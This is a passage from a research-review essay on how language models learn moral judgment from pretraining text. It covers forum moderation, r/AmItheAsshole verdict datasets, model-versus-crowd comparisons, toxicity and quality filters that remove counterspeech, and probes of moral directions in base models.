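
Suppose a forum's moderators make 60% of their removals for insults and 40% for spam. If a placeholder replaces the comment and there are no other clues, a well-fitted model will assign a 60% probability to the notice citing the insult rule, whatever the comment said. The model can learn how moderators phrase notices, which rules they cite and where they cite them. It could learn from the notice in the hostel thread that this forum bans attacks on groups, but not that calling families vermin is such an attack.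 The teacher's reply, if it survived, might give some indication of that.

If the page keeps both the comment and the notice, the model can connect them. To predict the notice, it then needs some sense of which comments break which rules, and Samory and colleagues' results show that a small model can learn this from labelled cases. It is an open question whether a large model would learn it from notices scattered through ordinary pretraining text, and whether it would then treat insults as wrong or only as against the rules.

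A comment without a notice is even harder to interpret, because a moderator may have approved it or may never have seen it. Reddit keeps approvals in logs that normally only moderators can read, but some forums have made theirs public. Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, used the logs of 49 such forums to compare approved comments with removed and unreviewed ones. The approved comments were closer to the removed ones than to the unreviewed ones in toxicity, anger and swearing. That makes sense, because moderators mostly review comments that somebody might want to remove.

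Samory then trained classifiers in the usual way, to distinguish removed comments from unreviewed ones. They were right about 74% of the time on new examples of the same kind, but only 58% of the time when distinguishing removed comments from approved ones. They kept just 46% of the approved comments and would have removed the rest. A data filter trained on the same contrast would probably make similar mistakes.

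Approving a comment doesn't mean endorsing it morally either. One approved comment claims that billionaires own every mainstream news outlet in the West, and that many of these billionaires are Jewish and push an agenda. Forums that publish their logs do so partly because they oppose censorship, so their moderators may be more permissive than most. But on any forum, the text available to a language model shows only that nobody removed such a comment, not whether moderators chose to allow it or neglected to review it.

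### A forum that judges its users

On r/AmItheAsshole, the story and the verdict usually stay together. People describe a quarrel from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer with one of five labels and usually give a reason. The table shows how often they used each label in a sample of 2,500 stories from *Scruples*, the first large dataset from the forum.

| Label | Stands for | Who is in the wrong | Share of judgments |
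|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the Asshole | The other party | 54.4% |
| YTA | You're the Asshole | The person asking | 29.8% |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | Nobody | 8.9% |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | Everybody | 4.8% |
| INFO | Not Enough Info | Can't say yet | 2.1% |

These labels give pretraining an unusually direct signal about moral judgment. If each label were a single token, a model that ignored the story and predicted each label at its overall frequency would have an average loss of 1.13 nats per label. To do better, it has to work out from the story whom the commenters will blame. In the hostel thread, by contrast, the model has to infer the teacher's verdict from her choice of words.

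The forum's subject matter is narrow, though. Researchers sorted a sample of 36,163 of its posts by topic and found that more than three-quarters were about family or romance and only 65 were about society at large. A model could become very good at predicting who should apologise in a family dispute without learning much about incitement or fraud.

For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 stories posted between November 2018 and April 2019, with 626,714 judgments. Half of the stories had eight judgments or fewer. The researchers counted only direct replies to the story, to make the judgments more independent. They also recovered each story's original wording from a bot's copy, because posters sometimes edit their stories in response to comments.

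They set models the task of predicting how the commenters would divide. A model that gives NTA a probability of 0.5 might mean that half the commenters will choose it, or that all of them will agree but the model can't tell which way. To separate these cases, the researchers had the model produce a positive number α_j for each label j. The predicted share of label j is then

α_j / Σ_k α_k

and a larger total means more confidence in that share. With two labels, α = (1, 1) and α = (50, 50) both predict an even split. For a story with eight judgments, the first treats a unanimous vote for one side as being just as likely as a 4–4 tie, while the second makes a tie far more likely.

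Language models from 2020 did poorly on full stories but much better on a companion set of 10,000 pairs of short actions, where paid annotators had marked the less ethical action in each pair. One pair compares asking a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library with putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five annotators thought the library request was worse. Lourie and colleagues suspect that the models did poorly on the full stories more because they had trouble following complicated stories than because they lacked basic moral judgment.

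*Social Chemistry 101* (2020) reuses 30,000 of the forum post titles in *Scruples* as descriptions of situations but leaves out the commenters' verdicts, so training on those titles would not teach a model whom the forum blamed.

### Bias in the crowd's verdicts

Commenters tend to judge people like themselves more leniently. Hou, Daumé III and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, analysed 126,716 comments for which they could establish the age and gender of both the poster and the commenter. Commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender, and the gap grew to 5.4 points if the other party to the quarrel was of a different gender. They were also somewhat more lenient towards people close to their own age.

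These are correlations, although the researchers controlled for the post's topic, length and popularity and for differences between individual commenters. The effects are small compared with the forum's general leniency, with 70% of comments clearing the poster. Who comments may matter more. Women wrote 81% of the comments in this sample, but it includes only people who had stated their age and gender in their own posts, so the figure for the whole forum may differ. A model trained on the forum learns the verdicts of the people who comment there, including any favouritism they show.

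Commenters can also see what others have written before them. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on the effect of seeing others' verdicts. The 2,159 participants judged dilemmas from a set of 135 taken from the forum, and some then saw how its users had divided, without any of the arguments. Among those who saw the split, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed sides or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group that did not see it.

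The experiment shows that a count of opinions alone can change people's judgments, though it was run in a survey rather than on the forum. If the same happens on the forum, a story's first few verdicts influence later ones, so a hundred matching labels are weaker evidence of what people think than a hundred independent answers would be. The next-token loss still gives every copy of the verdict full weight.

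### Comparing models with the crowd

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten language models judge dilemmas as r/AmItheAsshole users do. They started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and had a model retell each one without the forum's jargon and format. They then asked the model three times whether each retelling came from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, which they reduced to "acceptable" (NTA) or "unacceptable" (YTA).

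Each model judged a dilemma as many times as people had. The measure was the gap between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did:

Δ = |P_human(acceptable) − P_model(acceptable)|

GPT models did best among the single models, with an average gap of 0.25, and Claude models followed at 0.28. Pooling all the models' answers reduced the gap to 0.22. The models matched people well on dilemmas where at least 90% of commenters agreed. Where commenters split almost evenly, the gap for GPT models rose to 0.34, and even the best models often settled on one answer, usually "acceptable".

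Arithmetic explains some of this pattern. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agreed and 0.5 when they split evenly. The dilemmas were spread fairly evenly across that range, so its average gap would be about 0.25, the same as the GPT models'. A model that answered at random would also average about 0.25, but it would do worst where people agreed. The real models did best there, so they behaved more like the model that follows the majority. They failed mainly by giving a single answer to dilemmas that divided people.

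The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 types. The models' ten most common types made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The researchers then sampled values that people tend to raise on each topic and added them to the prompt. This improved the match with human judgments by 64.3%, so the models could evidently produce a wider range of judgments than they gave by default.

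A second comparison, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), tested how easily the verdicts change. Four models judged 2,939 posts from January to March 2025, along with altered versions of each. Small edits that didn't affect the moral question, such as a change in the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Verdicts changed about as often when the models judged the same text again.

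Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and retelling it in the first person without the forum's language changed 21.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and found that all kept the original conflict. Across all the edits, verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable, changing in 54% of cases, while verdicts against the other party changed in 8.9%.

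Some additions meant to favor the narrator had the opposite effect. In one story, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models first said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three models switched to blaming him. Across all the stories, lines of this kind raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points, whereas flattery would have lowered it.

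The models were far more lenient when nobody asked for a verdict. On a smaller set of 1,200 original and altered stories, they blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a label, but in 9.2% when they received the story with no instructions. Without instructions, they mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. When a change of format switched the verdict between blaming and clearing the narrator, it favoured the narrator 1,715 times and went against them 395 times.

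The 38.2% figure is not the models' normal rate of blame, because the researchers chose equal numbers of stories for each type of verdict. The figures also depend on another model's labelling of the free-form advice, a task on which two human annotators reached a κ of only 0.57. The annotators agreed much better on whether the advice blamed the narrator at all (κ = 0.76), and labelling errors could not easily explain such a large difference in leniency.

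The models probably didn't pick up this leniency from the forum. Commenters there clear most posters, but they tell nearly a third that they were wrong, even though no researcher asks them to choose a label. More likely, a model given only a story responds as the helpful assistant that post-training made it, and a model asked for a verdict responds more like a forum commenter. The experiment can't confirm this because it did not compare base models with assistants.

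Irrelevant text can shift verdicts too. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before 250 posts from the forum. Unpleasant passages made a small Gemma model 7.1 percentage points more likely to say everybody was at fault. The effects varied between models and were not statistically significant for GPT-4.1, the largest one tested. Newer models have since replaced all the ones used in these comparisons, so the size of the effects may have changed.

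### Whether models learned their verdicts from Reddit

Even close agreement with the forum would not show that a model had learned its verdicts there. Most people think it is wrong to read a partner's diary, and they say so in novels, advice columns and religious texts as well as on Reddit. A model could reach the same verdict from any of these, or from the preferences that developers trained into it later. High agreement is also easy to reach on a forum that finds most posters not at fault, since a model that answered NTA every time would have matched 70% of the comments in Hou and colleagues' sample.

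A more specific worry is that the model has seen the post it is judging, along with the comments, and remembers the verdict. Both large comparisons reduce this risk by using recent posts. Russo and colleagues chose posts from after the GPT models' training cutoff, the date at which their training data end, so those models can't have memorised the verdicts in pretraining. But they tested models from six families, and the precaution works only for models whose cutoff falls before the posts.

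Their retellings make it harder for a model to recognise the forum and answer in its style. But only GPT-4o-mini checked whether the retellings were recognisable, and other models might have spotted some that it missed. Keeping just 7.2% of the posts may also have left an unusual set of dilemmas.

Testing a model on posts newer than its training data rules out a remembered answer, but not the forum's influence. A model trained on years of older threads could have learned how the forum's users judge and applied that to a new quarrel. This doesn't matter much when testing whether a model can judge unfamiliar cases, but it means that new posts don't establish where the model's judgments came from.

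Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewording test provides some evidence that models learn habits of judgment from the forum's threads. Removing the forum's jargon and format changed some verdicts, as expected if those features trigger such habits. But the edits also changed how the narrator came across, and the researchers altered the instructions to fit each version, so these differences may explain the changed verdicts. A direct test would pretrain two otherwise identical models, one without any text from the forum, and compare their verdicts on new stories. Researchers could also trace a model's moral answers to particular training documents, which is less direct but doesn't require a second pretraining run.

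## What data filters do to text that criticises harm

A model can learn from people's judgments of wrongdoing only if the pages that contain them pass the data filters. Developers discard most of the web text they crawl, partly to remove harmful material, and a page that condemns an act tends to use the same words as pages that promote it. Researchers have audited several filters to see how often they confuse the two. These audits measure which text reaches a model, but none isolates the effect of losing that criticism on what the model learns.

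Developers seldom publish their filters in full. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones mostly describe filtering in general terms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, mentions automated filtering of "not safe for work" content and personal data, and describes detectors for individual harms as future work. A few teams have documented their pipelines in more detail, and these pipelines share several steps.

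### Addresses and word lists

A pipeline usually starts with checks that take little compute, and the fastest uses only a page's address. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, excludes every page from a blacklist of websites. If the hostel thread were on a blacklisted forum, this filter would remove the teacher's rebuttal and the moderator's notice along with the man's post.

Site owners can also ask AI developers not to use their pages. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open Swiss model, reports that applying the requests in place in January 2025 to everything crawled since 2013 removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. If newspapers make these requests more often than other sites do, as seems likely, the corpus loses a lot of reporting and comment on wrongdoing, even though the requests have nothing to do with harm.

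The word filter for C4, a large and widely used web corpus, removed any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally used to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter therefore removed essays that quoted a listed slur to explain why it is cruel, along with pages that used the slur to insult people. A page that calls people vermin may pass the filter, because "vermin" isn't obscene.

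*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) sorted 100,000 of the excluded pages into groups with similar vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The study didn't count how many pages condemned something, but pages about law and politics probably contain more criticism of harmful acts than most.

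### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores the whole text, so in principle it can take context into account. The Apertus team trained one for each of nine languages on labelled examples. An example counted as toxic if it scored above zero on any of five scales, such as religious bias or violence and abuse. The team then removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, provide a rare measurement of how much criticism such a filter removes. They wrote phrases typical of the views they wanted to exclude, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race." A language model then estimated how likely each phrase was to follow the opening of each page. A page's score was

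s(d) = max_t log p(t | d)

where d is the page's opening and t is one of the phrases. A high score means that at least one of the phrases would fit in well, which suggests that the page holds similar views. Eleven of the researchers' colleagues read samples of high-scoring and low-scoring pages and labelled them.

| Label | Share of pages proposed for removal | Share of pages proposed for keeping |
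|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Exposition or counterspeech | 5.86% | 0.80% |
| Not harmful | 83.16% | 92.66% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.55% | 5.88% |

If the pages proposed for removal were the top-scoring tenth of the corpus, as the paper suggests, we can calculate that the filter would have removed about 61% of the harmful pages, 45% of the exposition and counterspeech, and 9% of the harmless pages. Ngo and colleagues finally used a narrower filter, which removed 3.7% of the corpus.

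One explanation for the loss of counterspeech is that it shares language with the speech it criticises. A page that rebuts racist claims usually repeats them, which makes another racist claim a likely continuation of the text. Reading only the opening probably makes this worse, since the filter would score a page that begins with a racist quotation on that quotation, even if the rest of the page rebuts it.

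Developers can set aside the text a classifier flags instead of deleting it. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) moved documents in its Portuguese corpus with a toxicity score above 3 into a separate subset, so that other researchers could study them. Models trained on the main subset still don't learn from those documents, but somebody could recover the criticism of harm in them.

### Quality classifiers

Quality classifiers usually remove far more text than safety filters do. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compared two popular ones on a corpus of 200 billion tokens, keeping the 30 billion that each scored highest. The FineWeb-Edu classifier estimates how educational a page is. The DCLM classifier estimates how closely a page resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

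Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the original corpus. Their share fell to 4.4% with FineWeb-Edu and rose to 12.4% with DCLM. Because each classifier kept only 15% of the corpus, FineWeb-Edu kept about 8% of this text and DCLM about 22%. The share of news articles fell from 9.0% to 6.7% with FineWeb-Edu and 3.9% with DCLM. The share of essays, editorials and similar nonfiction rose from 6.6% to 13.7% and 11.0%, respectively.

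These figures describe types of page, not the opinions on them, but they suggest that the choice of quality classifier affects whose objections end up in a model's training data. Data filtered with the FineWeb-Edu classifier would contain more condemnation from essayists and less from people arguing in forum threads like the hostel one.

Text that passes a quality filter isn't necessarily safe, either. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained two quality classifiers, one to favour text like Wikipedia's and the other to favour text like pages that Reddit users had recommended. The first removed 15% of all sentences but only about 10% of those that harm filters had flagged, and the second removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the flagged ones. The Apertus team skipped toxicity filtering for corpora selected for educational value because it considered them already filtered by that selection. Stranisci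 and Hardmeier's results are a reason to doubt this, although they come from different classifiers.

### Safe, topical and toxic pages

Most harm filters sort text into two classes, harmful and harmless, so they have no obvious class for a page about suicide prevention or a history of race riots. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) uses three classes. A safe page is unrelated to any of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-harm. A toxic page promotes one of these harms, while a topical page discusses one without promoting it. For hate and violence, topical text includes neutral records of extremist activity, criticism of violent ideologies, and campaigning against hate.

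To build a test set, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out about 50,000 possibly relevant pages from a million in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They sampled 491 pages to cover all five harms, along with some unrelated pages. Two in-house experts labelled each page independently and discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77 on a measure related to κ.

The researchers then refined a prompt for GPT-4o until its labels came close to the experts'. The prompt reached an F1 of 0.83 on toxic pages, compared with 0.63 for Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. They used it to label 3 million pages from three sources, two of which, C4 and FineWeb, are filtered corpora built from Common Crawl.

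| Corpus | Toxic pages | Topical pages | Toxic: hate and violence | Topical: hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.44% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.81% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.63% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

In all three, pages that discuss hate and violence far outnumber pages that promote them. But the topical figures include neutral reporting as well as criticism, and the totals also include pages such as clinical advice on sexual health. The share of pages that condemn harm must therefore be smaller, and Mendu and colleagues don't estimate it.

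Topical shares are higher in C4 and FineWeb, but the filters may still have removed many topical pages. Mendu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the loss of shopping sites, which leaves proportionally more news, health and law. A filter that kept 10% of all pages and 20% of topical ones would double the topical share while discarding 80% of the topical pages.

The table also shows a problem with removing a fixed share of documents, as the Apertus team did. If 3.9% of FineWeb is toxic and a filter removes 5%, more than a fifth of the pages it removes must be non-toxic, even if its classifier is perfect. Topical pages would probably be the first non-toxic pages removed, because they most closely resemble toxic ones. This comparison is rough because the two teams define toxicity differently.

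Running GPT-4o on a whole corpus would cost too much, so Mendu and colleagues trained a small model, HarmFormer, on 253,000 pages labelled by GPT-4o. Its F1 was 0.85 on toxic pages, measured against GPT-4o's labels rather than the experts', but only 0.51 on hate and violence. About 41% of the pages it flagged as promoting hate or violence did not have that label, and it missed 56% of the pages that did. Most of its false alarms were pages that only reported an incident. GPT-4o had trouble with the same pages, so HarmFormer may have learned some of these errors from its training labels. Even a classifier built to preserve topical text has difficulty doing so for pages about hate, which include much of the counterspeech.

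### How a filter can remove more criticism than harm

When criticism of harm is common, a filter can remove more pages that criticise harm than pages that promote it. As an invented example, suppose that out of a million pages, 10,000 (1%) promote harm and 50,000 (5%) criticise it. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful pages and wrongly flags 20% of the critical ones would remove 9,000 harmful pages and 10,000 critical ones.

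In general, let h and c be the shares of harmful and critical pages, and let s and f be the shares of each that the filter flags. It removes more criticism than harm whenever

c·f > h·s

With the figures above, this happens when f exceeds 18%. If the filter also flags 1% of the other 940,000 pages, it removes another 9,400 harmless pages, and fewer than a third of all the pages it removes are harmful.

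The same filter leaves 1,000 harmful pages and 40,000 critical ones, so the ratio of criticism to harm rises from 5:1 to 40:1. Whether the filter does more good than damage depends on whether a model's values are shaped by that ratio, by the amount of harmful text or by the amount of criticism. Experiments that train models only on the safest pages, or that deliberately add toxic text, are relevant to this question.

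The 10,000 lost pages, a fifth of the criticism, probably also differ from the rest, because a filter is most likely to flag pages that quote the harmful words at length. Those pages show a model both the act and the objection to it. The pages that survive may condemn "hateful comments" without quoting any, so a model trained on them would see the objection but not the words that prompted it.

### Use and mention

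Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes that Jews are born greedy uses the claim, while someone who writes that this claim comes from medieval stereotypes mentions it to reject it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models and classifiers can tell the difference.

The researchers collected harmful statements, each paired with a reply. For hate speech, they used expert-written replies, some from MultiCONAN. For misinformation, much of it about COVID-19 vaccines, they used a mix of real social media posts and replies written by recruits. On average, a reply repeated a run of 3.4 words from the statement it answered.

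In the first task, GPT models classified each text as using harmful language or only mentioning it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. In the second task, the same models and some standard classifiers had to determine whether each text was itself hate speech or misinformation. The table gives the results for hate speech.

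| Classifier | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 25.6% | 13.3% |
| HateBERT (ToxiGen version) | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa hate speech | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

Most of these figures have wide margins of error, between 5 and 10 points. For misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10.2% of the replies, and one fake-news classifier flagged 97.9%.

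GPT-4's mistakes in the two tasks were correlated. It flagged 15.8% of the replies that it had misread as use, but only 4.5% of those it had read correctly. It flagged as hate speech 12.2% of the replies defending Jews and 0.8% of those defending migrants. Among replies to misinformation, it flagged 25.0% of those with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without. Replies with blunt words such as "fake" and "lying" were more likely to pass, while "please" was more common in the flagged replies. If data filters behave in the same way, they will be more likely to remove replies that quote a false claim and correct it politely.

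Gligorić and colleagues then taught GPT-4 the distinction between use and mention, using only a longer prompt. The prompt defined both terms, stated that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, and included a few examples and an instruction to reason step by step. With this prompt, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.6% of replies to hate speech, down from 8.9%, and still caught 77.6% of real hate speech, down from 80.0%. For misinformation, false alarms fell from 10.2% to 4.2% and correct detections from 92.0% to 89.6%.

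At the hate-speech rates, the filter would keep about 3,700 more critical pages in the invented million, but it would also let through about 240 more harmful ones. That looks like a good trade, though the rates come from tests on short replies, and whole web pages may be harder to classify. GPT-4 is also an old model now. Newer models may well need less help, but a developer with billions of pages to filter will often use a much smaller and cheaper one.

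Very simple models can learn to distinguish abuse from condemnation of it if they have the right examples. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) reports a test on 144 sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Half used a slur to abuse women, and half condemned the use of the same slur. The test hid the slurs, so a classifier had to rely on cues such as the Hindi for "wrong" or "don't say". The best word-counting model flagged none of the 72 condemnations as abuse and missed 14 of the 72 abusive sentences. Many web pages lack the explicit cues in these sentences.

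Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can use counterspeech to harass political opponents and quotation to hide what they really mean. A filter that spares every mention could therefore let through a page that repeats a racist claim at length under a token disclaimer. The prompt caused few misses of real hate speech, but that doesn't settle how serious this problem is, because nobody wrote the test statements to exploit the exemption.

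### Text by and about vulnerable groups

People who condemn bigotry usually name the group it targets, and many belong to that group. Filters that too readily remove text by or about such groups are therefore likely to remove condemnation of bigotry too, though nobody has measured how much.

The evidence on authorship comes from C4, where Dodge and colleagues used a model to estimate the English dialect of each page. The word list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Dialect is an imperfect guide to who wrote a page. Some of the difference may come from reclaimed slurs, which are less offensive when used within the group.

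Pages with terms for sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages with any other identity terms the researchers checked. They read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested how seven filters affect text about different groups of people. They used five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Among people from former colonies, or from minorities with roots there, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group,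 but generally more of women than of men. The two quality classifiers removed more mentions of men.

Some of the gap between women and men may come from the filters working as intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed was pornographic actor. The study also covers only people well known enough to be in a public database, so it doesn't measure what happens to a page about an unknown woman who has received threats.

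*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, covers mentions of groups as well as of named people. It compares filters using only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Because the comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, these rates overstate the chance that an ordinary sentence would be removed. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged slightly fewer of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5% against 5.7%), because it contains no terms of abuse for them.

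Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters had flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so the figure can't be generalised to everything that filters remove, and two students can't represent everyone's judgment. Where hate was at issue, the students gave hate speech or discrimination as a reason for removing 14 sentences and first-person testimony as a reason for keeping 16.

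## Moral judgment and refusal before and after post-training

A base model finishes pretraining with a good deal of moral knowledge, however much criticism of harm gets past the data filters. Researchers have found signs of this knowledge in the network's internal activity and in its answers. Base models also refuse some harmful requests, though far fewer than finished assistants do. Most of this evidence comes from measuring models that others had already trained, so it shows what a model has learned but not which texts it learned this from.

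### The moral direction

A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a line through this space with approved actions towards one end and condemned actions towards the other. They used a version of BERT adapted to represent whole sentences. BERT is an early language model that fills in missing words rather than continuing a text.

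The researchers picked verbs for good, neutral and bad actions, such as "help" and "steal", and put each into several questions of the form "Should I lie?". They averaged the vectors for each verb and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. That direction, m, accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Any other phrase could then get a score:

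score = u · m

Here u is the phrase's vector, and the product measures how far the phrase lies along m. The researchers rescaled the scores so that "kill people" scored −1.

They then asked 29 students and 234 online participants 117 such yes-or-no questions. BERT's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online participants' at 0.79. BERT distinguished killing people from killing time, which it scored 0.4. But it gave eating meat −0.6, almost as low as the −0.7 it gave eating humans, while the students were evenly divided about meat and most online participants approved. It gave helping old people only 0.1.

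The choice of verbs mattered a great deal. When the researchers repeated the analysis with random verbs, the correlation was moderate at best. Their own sense of good and bad therefore helped them find the line, but that doesn't explain why the line also worked on material they hadn't used to find it. The line correctly identified the more acceptable statement in 84% of 966 pairs from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments by paid annotators and others.

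The researchers also used the direction to block words while another model, GPT-2, was generating text. The share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%.

BERT learned mainly from books and Wikipedia, so a model can acquire a rough sense of approval and disapproval with few forum threads in its training data.

### Moral foundations inside base models

A single scale from good to bad doesn't show why something is wrong. According to moral foundations theory in psychology, people's moral judgments draw on several separate concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for each of these five concerns in seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and in the assistants built from them.

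They started with about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, most of which a language model had written and people had checked. A further set described breaches of mere convention. For each foundation they computed a direction by subtraction:

v = (average activity on the foundation's scenarios) − (average activity on the contrasting scenarios)

To test the directions on natural text, the researchers ran Reddit posts through the models. Human annotators had labelled the posts by foundation, but the models saw only the text. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the posts with the matching label lay further along that foundation's direction than the comparison posts.

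The separation was sometimes slight. In the weakest cases, a randomly chosen matching post would outscore a randomly chosen comparison post just over 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also reported each combination at whichever layer of the network separated the posts best, which makes the results look better. Authority was the easiest foundation to pick out and loyalty the hardest.

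An intervention gives stronger, causal evidence that the models use these directions. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity along one of them, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 combinations across the base models and assistants. The experiment doesn't show which training text created the directions.

Some evidence on when such directions form comes from OLMo-2 1B, a small model whose developer published copies saved during pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes on the model, one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and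 topic, and its weights define a direction.

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. In the finished model, the moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with each other, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and formality. The six foundations are therefore related but distinct. The table shows how this relationship developed during early pretraining.

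| Training step | Average cosine between moral directions | Accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

Anything a model learns this early must depend on common patterns in its training text. A filter that removes a fifth of the criticism of harm would probably leave plenty to learn these basic distinctions from. Finer judgments, which the probes don't measure, may depend more on rarer text.

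The comparison with non-moral concepts guards against mistaking the effect of shared neutral sentences for a similarity between concepts. When Reblitz-Richardson compared all the non-moral concepts with the same pool of neutral sentences, their directions had an average cosine of 0.53. Giving every sentence its own neutral partner removed the effect. But the study had no comparison with emotional sentences that weren't moral, so the common element could be emotion. Each probe also fitted 2,049 parameters to only 64 sentences, all written or selected with the help of a language model.

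The two studies are evidence that models recognize which moral issue a text is about, but they don't show which side a model takes. A post demanding obedience to the police and a post mocking that demand are both about authority. In the hostel thread, the man's threat and the teacher's rebuttal would both register as being about harm. A separate test is needed to find out which of them a model judges to be wrong.

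### Drawing verdicts from a base model without human labels

A base model can give a poor answer to a moral question simply because it hasn't learned to answer questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tried to avoid this problem with Internal Coherence Maximization, which other researchers had developed for tasks such as checking mathematics. The method uses the model to find a whole set of verdicts that fit together.

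The input is a list of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and each needs the label True or False. The method searches for the labels with the highest score, which in simplified form is

score = a · Σ log p(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions)

Here x_i is a claim, y_i is its label, p is the probability the base model assigns to that label given the other claims and their labels, and a sets the balance between the two parts. Labeling both "A is more pleasant than B" and "B is more pleasant than A" as true would count as a contradiction.

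The search starts with random labels on a few claims and uses no information about which labels are right. It then picks a claim, proposes a label for it, repairs any contradiction this creates, and keeps the result if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor set of labels.

If the current labels mark "robbing a pensioner is wrong" and "kicking a dog is wrong" as true, a model that has learned what these acts have in common can easily predict "True" for "poisoning a well is wrong". If the labels were random, the earlier ones would not help it predict the next.

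This method could fail because the most coherent set of labels might track something other than morality, such as whether a claim sounds polite. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods based only on consistency often failed in this way. They could tell that theirs had found something close to morality because they compared its labels with human ones.

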